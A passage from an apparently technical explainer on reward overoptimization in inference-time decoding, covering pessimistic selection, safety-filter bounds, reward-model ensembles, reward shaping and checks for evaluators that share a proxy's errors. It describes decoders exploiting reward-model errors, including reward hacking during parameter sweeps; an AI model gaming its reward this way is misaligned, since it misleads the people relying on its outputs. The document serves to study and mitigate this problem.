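Squaring heavily penalizes raising a rare answer's probability by a large factor. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion answer raised to 1%, the KL divergence was only 0.15 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 50,000.

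With a penalty weight γ, the best distribution is

q(y) = π(y) × max( 0, (r(y) − c)/γ ),

where the cutoff c makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer's weight therefore grows in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. A larger γ means less pressure. The decoder draws from this distribution approximately, by rejection sampling:

1. It samples n answers from the base model and scores them.
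2. It finds the cutoff c at which the weights average 1 over the pool.
3. It goes through the answers one at a time and accepts each with probability (r − c)/(R − c), where R is the highest possible score. It never accepts an answer that scores below c.
4. It returns the first answer it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further sample from the base model.

Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, with R = 1. At γ = 0.1 the cutoff is 0.55. The decoder accepts the 0.6 candidate with probability 11% and the 0.9 candidate with probability 78%, and always rejects the other two. At γ = 0.5 the cutoff drops to 0.05, and the decoder accepts the four candidates with probabilities 16%, 47%, 58% and 89%.

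When scores lie between 0 and 1, the target distribution never multiplies an answer's probability by more than 1 + 1/γ. At γ = 0.1 that is a factor of 11, however many answers the decoder samples. A flaw that appears in one sample out of 10,000 would then appear in less than 0.11% of outputs, even if answers with the flaw get the highest possible score, while best-of-10,000 would return such an answer 63% of the time. A KL penalty of the same weight can multiply an answer's probability by up to exp(10), about 22,000.

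In the top-5% example, pessimistic selection with γ = 0.13 reaches an expected quality of 0.65, slightly above best-of-4. It returns a worthless top answer about as often as best-of-4 does, but it never returns an answer below its cutoff at the 49th percentile.

Huang and colleagues describe their method's performance as not degrading with n, which is a narrower guarantee than it sounds. They prove that once n is large enough, the shortfall from a target distribution is at most a constant times

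ε√C + γC + ε²/γ,

where ε is the score's root-mean-square error and C measures coverage, as before. Nothing in this expression grows with n. Quality can still fall as n rises if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. The level may be low. With ε = 0.02 and C = 100, the best choice is γ = 0.002, and each of the three terms is 0.2 on a quality scale of 0 to 1. Developers rarely know ε or C, so they have to tune γ on calibration data.

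The next table gives results for Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 answers per question. Each cell shows two changes in accuracy relative to a single sample, first for best-of-8,192 and then for pessimistic selection. The MMLU questions are multiple-choice problems in mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6%, +0.9% | −5.6%, −0.7% | +3.3%, +3.4% |
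| Gemma-based, 2B | +4.1%, +5.6% | +7.6%, +14.3% | +15.4%, +18.4% |
| Llama-based, 3B | +12.1%, +12.0% | +25.4%, +24.5% | +41.7%, +41.5% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1%, +12.4% | +16.2%, +21.1% | +21.7%, +26.7% |

Pessimism clearly prevented the loss with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. Most other differences are within the margin of error, which is about 4 to 6 points for each MMLU and MATH figure. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the best γ but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Tuning n would have avoided at least part of the decline on GSM8K. Their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal when an answer is simply right or wrong, and they expect larger gains from pessimism on tasks that also grade the reasoning.

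### Pessimism behind a safety filter

Wachi and colleagues applied the same idea to answers that had passed a safety filter. They prove that the share of unsafe answers returned can differ from κ, the unsafe share among answers that pass the filter, by at most

√( (C − 1) κ (1 − κ) ),

where C now measures how far selection concentrates on particular answers within the filtered group. With κ = 9% and C = 1.1, the unsafe share could still reach 18%. The bound limits how much selection adds to the filter's mistakes, but it can't remove them.

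In the test on harmful requests, pessimism kept the unsafe rate closer to that of random selection than best-of-n did when the Beaver reward model ranked the answers. With Skywork, pessimism did worse than best-of-n. At 256 answers, 8.7% of the answers it returned were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n and 9.1% for a single answer. Pessimism holds back from the top-ranked answers, so it loses some of the benefit of searching whenever the score is reliable for those answers. Skywork tended to rank safe answers highest, so pessimism lost most of that benefit.

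Wachi and colleagues also derive a check that developers can run on calibration data. Choose a reward threshold, then count how many safe and how many unsafe answers a pool of n would be expected to contain that pass the filter and score above it. If the expected numbers are a safe and b unsafe answers, and a is below 1, the decoder returns an unsafe answer with probability at least

(1 − a)(1 − e^(−b)).

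Suppose 0.3% of samples pass the filter and score above the threshold but are unsafe, and 0.01% pass both and are safe. At n = 1,000, the expected number of safe answers, a, is 0.1 and the expected number of unsafe ones, b, is 3, so the decoder returns an unsafe answer at least 85% of the time. A related formula gives an upper limit on the unsafe rate, which is 10% if the threshold leaves an expected 0.05 unsafe answers and 3 safe ones.

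### Combining several reward models

Pessimistic selection distrusts every high score equally. An ensemble of reward models can distrust only the answers on which the models disagree, and according to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the predominant way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran an influential early test using the gold-model design of Gao and his coauthors. They trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways:

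- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores.

Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance prevented overoptimization up to n = 12,500. Taking the mean also prevented it when the training labels were accurate, but not when 25% of them were wrong. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than single models' scores when the labels were accurate, and up to about 75% higher when 25% were wrong.

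These methods address errors that differ between the models. If each of five models independently overrated 1% of bad answers, all five would overrate the same one only once in ten billion, so the lowest score would almost always be sound. If they all learned the same mistake, the lowest score would be wrong 1% of the time, no better than a single model. Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of judges,

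J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where J is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above 2. In a test with real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5.

Afrin and Shihab later compared six ways of combining or choosing among five judges on grade-school mathematics, with 32 candidates per question. Averaging the five judges raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge. Taking the lowest score and penalizing variance both scored 10.8%, but no rule reliably beat the plain mean, which scored 10.0%. This is consistent with the earlier result, because selecting from 32 candidates applies much less optimization pressure than selecting from 12,500. The test was also weak, with only 120 questions and a small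 generating model that answered correctly 3% of the time.

The main drawback is the computation needed to score every answer several times. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) avoids most of this computation by attaching ten small output layers, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, to one frozen 2-billion-parameter network. One pass through the network produces all ten scores. But the layers all use the same internal features, so they probably share more errors than separately trained models would.

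### Limiting the reward itself

Reward shaping changes the score before the decoder optimizes it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment*, use it to address a problem caused by the KL penalty. Suppose a base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user assigns them rewards of 1 and 2. At a reward strength of 1, reweighting raises the neutral answer's probability only to 23%. Replacing the rewards with 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. With only two answers, tripling the reward strength would have the same effect.

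Shaping differs from added pressure when there are many answers, because the new reward has an upper limit. Wang and colleagues prove that among rewards between 0 and B, the best choice gives B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it, assuming the original reward measures what users want. They set the threshold separately for each prompt from ten sampled answers, and use a smooth version in practice:

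shaped reward = B × σ( a(r − m) ),

where m is the threshold and a controls how sharply the reward rises around it. An answer with an absurdly high score gets no more than B, so a single extreme error can't dominate the decoder.

A threshold also helps with errors confined to the top of the range if developers set it with calibration data. In the top-5% example, returning the first sampled answer above the 69th percentile gives an expected quality of 0.69 and takes about three samples on average. No rule that weights higher percentiles at least as heavily as lower ones can give a higher expected quality in that example. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the threshold from the reward model's scores, which contain no information about where they are wrong.

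They tested shaping with ARGS and controlled decoding, two of the guided decoders described earlier. With one dataset and model, shaping raised ARGS's average reward from 3.26 to 3.40 and controlled decoding's from 3.10 to 3.37. GPT-4 rated the shaped version as better than or equal to the unshaped one in 67% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so the advantage could be small. For example, 37% wins, 30% ties and 33% losses would give the same figure. Shaping added about 0.03 seconds to an answer that takes ARGS 14 seconds. Capping rewards at B was less reliable, and it lowered controlled decoding's average reward to 2.96 because it removed the differences between good answers.

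### Learning to ignore or invert a score

All of these methods assume that a higher proxy score indicates a better answer at least part of the time. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, by researchers at Mitsubishi Electric, drops this assumption. Its decoder takes a weighted sum of several models' scores, and the weights can be negative. It learns the weights from a small set of answers of known quality, using gradient steps to raise the average quality of the answers it selects. The paper describes this as learning when to trust, ignore or invert each score.

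One experiment paired a vision-language model with an artificial scorer on multiple-choice science questions. The researchers controlled how often the scorer favoured the right option and used 200 questions to set the weights. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for random guessing, its weight became negative. A scorer that does worse than guessing is still useful for ruling out options, because the one it favours is less likely to be right than a random guess. HedgeTune, which doesn't allow negative weights, could only set the weight to zero and use the base model alone.

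Inversion may be much less useful for open-ended text. A multiple-choice question has at most five possible answers, but in a large pool of texts, the lowest-scoring ones may be incoherent as well as unlike those that wrongly receive high scores.

In the second experiment, one of four language models wrote up to 200 answers to each GSM8K problem, and all four scored them by average log-probability per token. The table shows accuracy averaged over pool sizes from 20 to 200 answers.

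| Model that wrote the answers | Single sample | Strongest best-of-n | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

The combination beat the strongest best-of-n by one to three points, except when Phi-3.5-mini wrote the answers. For the two weakest writers, most of the weight went to Phi-3.5-mini's score. A single sample from Phi-3.5-mini was more accurate than any selection from the other models' answers, so it would have been better to have Phi-3.5-mini write the answers. The method takes more compute than HedgeTune because every model has to score every candidate, and correlated errors limit its benefit as they do for ensembles.

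### When no single n measures the pressure

The best-of-n formulas assume that the decoder samples candidates independently, so Wachi and colleagues exclude beam search and tree search from their results. Afrin and Shihab extend some bounds to searches in which each step depends on earlier scores, but only if the scorer's errors stay as well behaved after each step. There is no reason to expect this with a gradient decoder, because it moves toward whatever raises the score, including the scorer's errors.

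Developers can still run the same experiment with a different horizontal axis. Plotting true quality against the proxy score that the decoder reached puts different methods on a common scale. KL divergence gives another comparison for decoders that sample from altered next-token probabilities. Its estimate for one answer is

Σ log( q(token) / p(token) ),

where q is the decoder's probability for each token it chose and p is the base model's. Averaging over many answers gives the divergence. Gradient decoders that revise whole answers have no simple q, so developers can instead record how probable the finished text is under the unmodified model. A sharp fall in that probability as the reward rises is a warning that the decoder has left ordinary text, where the reward model learned to judge.

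Each family also has its own settings to vary. For a contrastive decoder, the sweep should start at a contrast strength of zero and include runs with the plausibility filter alone, so that the filter's benefit isn't credited to the contrast. In O'Brien and Lewis's tests, the best strength varied with both task and model size, so one sweep isn't enough. Reading the outputs can show whether the decoder makes the two errors the filter exists to prevent, which are choosing odd tokens and passing over easy ones.

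Guided decoders need a sweep over the guidance weight and the number of candidates together, because the best weight for PARGS depended on how many tokens it considered. Wang and colleagues swept the strength of each unshaped decoder and kept the best value before reward hacking or incoherence set in. The held-out evaluator should score finished answers, since scores for partial answers may mean little. Guided decoders also need to be compared with plain best-of-n using the same amount of computation, because step-by-step search often fails to beat it.

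A gradient decoder optimizes harder when it takes more steps, takes larger steps or can change more of the answer. Comparing it with a run that takes random steps of the same size shows how much of any gain comes from the gradient. Random movement accounted for about half of GradCuit's improvement. If the score comes from a probe, developers should compare the score reached during decoding with the probe's score when the unmodified model processes the finished text. If the second score is much lower, the decoder changed the activations more than it changed the answer.

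### Signs that the evaluator shares the proxy's errors

All of this depends on the evaluator making different mistakes from the proxy. If both favour long answers, both curves will rise as the answers get longer, whether or not they get better. The gold model and the proxy shared this kind of error in the sponge riddle.

Agreement between the two can't rule this out. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error common to all judges can't be detected from their scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, they give the same scores as they would if the answer were that much better. Distinguishing a good answer from a shared mistake therefore requires outside evidence.

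The first check is for a shared base model or shared training data. The second is whether the conclusion holds with a different evaluator. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out evaluators from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When evaluators disagree that much, the best setting could depend mainly on which one the developers used.

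Another test is to alter answers in ways that shouldn't matter. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Akter and colleagues that uses controlled changes to text to separate a judge's response to exploitable features from its response to content. If padding an answer with empty sentences raises both the proxy score and the evaluator's score, the evaluator can't detect that kind of exploitation.

With a second independent evaluator, developers can in principle estimate the proxy's error. They subtract each evaluator's score from the proxy score, multiply the two differences, and average the products over many answers. The evaluators' random mistakes cancel out if they are unrelated to each other and to the proxy's. Afrin and Shihab tried a version of this on GSM8K with 80 pairs of answers and estimated that a useful result would need about 100,000 pairs. For most developers, a more practical test is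 to have people compare the winning answers at the chosen setting with those at a much lower one, without knowing which is which. If the evaluator's scores clearly improve but the readers see no improvement, the evaluator probably shares the proxy's errors.
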